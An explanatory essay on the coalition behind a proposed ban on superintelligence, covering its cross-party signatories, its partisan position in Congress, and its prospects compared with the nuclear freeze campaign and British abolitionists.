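A coalition that states its fear of superintelligence has an advantage over the coalition against data centres, because no cooling system or children's filter would give the first group's members what they want. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition also attracted signatories who agree on very little else, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Sobel's amendment in Britain had sponsors from several parties too.

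In Congress the ban looks more partisan. Its best-known sponsors, Sanders, Casar and Ansari, all caucus with the Democrats. Steinhauser, who once managed a Republican senator's campaign and might have brought others with him, preferred a milder measure. But Newsweek found the parties close together on AI safety and far apart on data centres, so Republicans may find it easier to support a law about loss of control than a halt to construction. These findings are averages, though, and a Republican who tells Newsweek's researchers that safety matters may still refuse to vote for a bill sponsored by Sanders.

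Coalitions built on existential risk can split too. Suppose a company announces that it has learned how to control a superintelligence, and several well-known scientists agree. Supporters who wanted proof of safety might leave, while others would distrust the proof or object to replacing humans at all. The 2025 statement's two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, only postpone this disagreement.

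Fear can also fade after a partial success. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and testing nuclear weapons, and was open about the danger of nuclear war. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that year voters in several states approved freeze resolutions. The House passed one in 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Within a few years the movement had shrunk badly, partly because Ronald Reagan had begun to negotiate with Moscow. Many people who had joined out of fear of war felt safer and left, although both countries still had thousands of warheads.

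British campaigners against slavery kept going for much longer. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes encouragement from them in Transformer. They founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself ended in most of the empire about three decades later. They first asked only for an end to the trade, but their later demand to end slavery could hardly have surprised anyone who had heard them condemn the trade's cruelty.

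The coalition for a ban on superintelligence is too young to compare with either movement. Most signatories have done nothing since signing, and many of the newest supporters joined in September 2026. Axios found that month that the idea of AI killing everyone had become a "gut-level question" for millions of people, but noted that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before then. If a quiet year follows, electricity bills will still remind people of those older complaints, while supporters of the ban will need some other way to keep people thinking about a danger they can't see.
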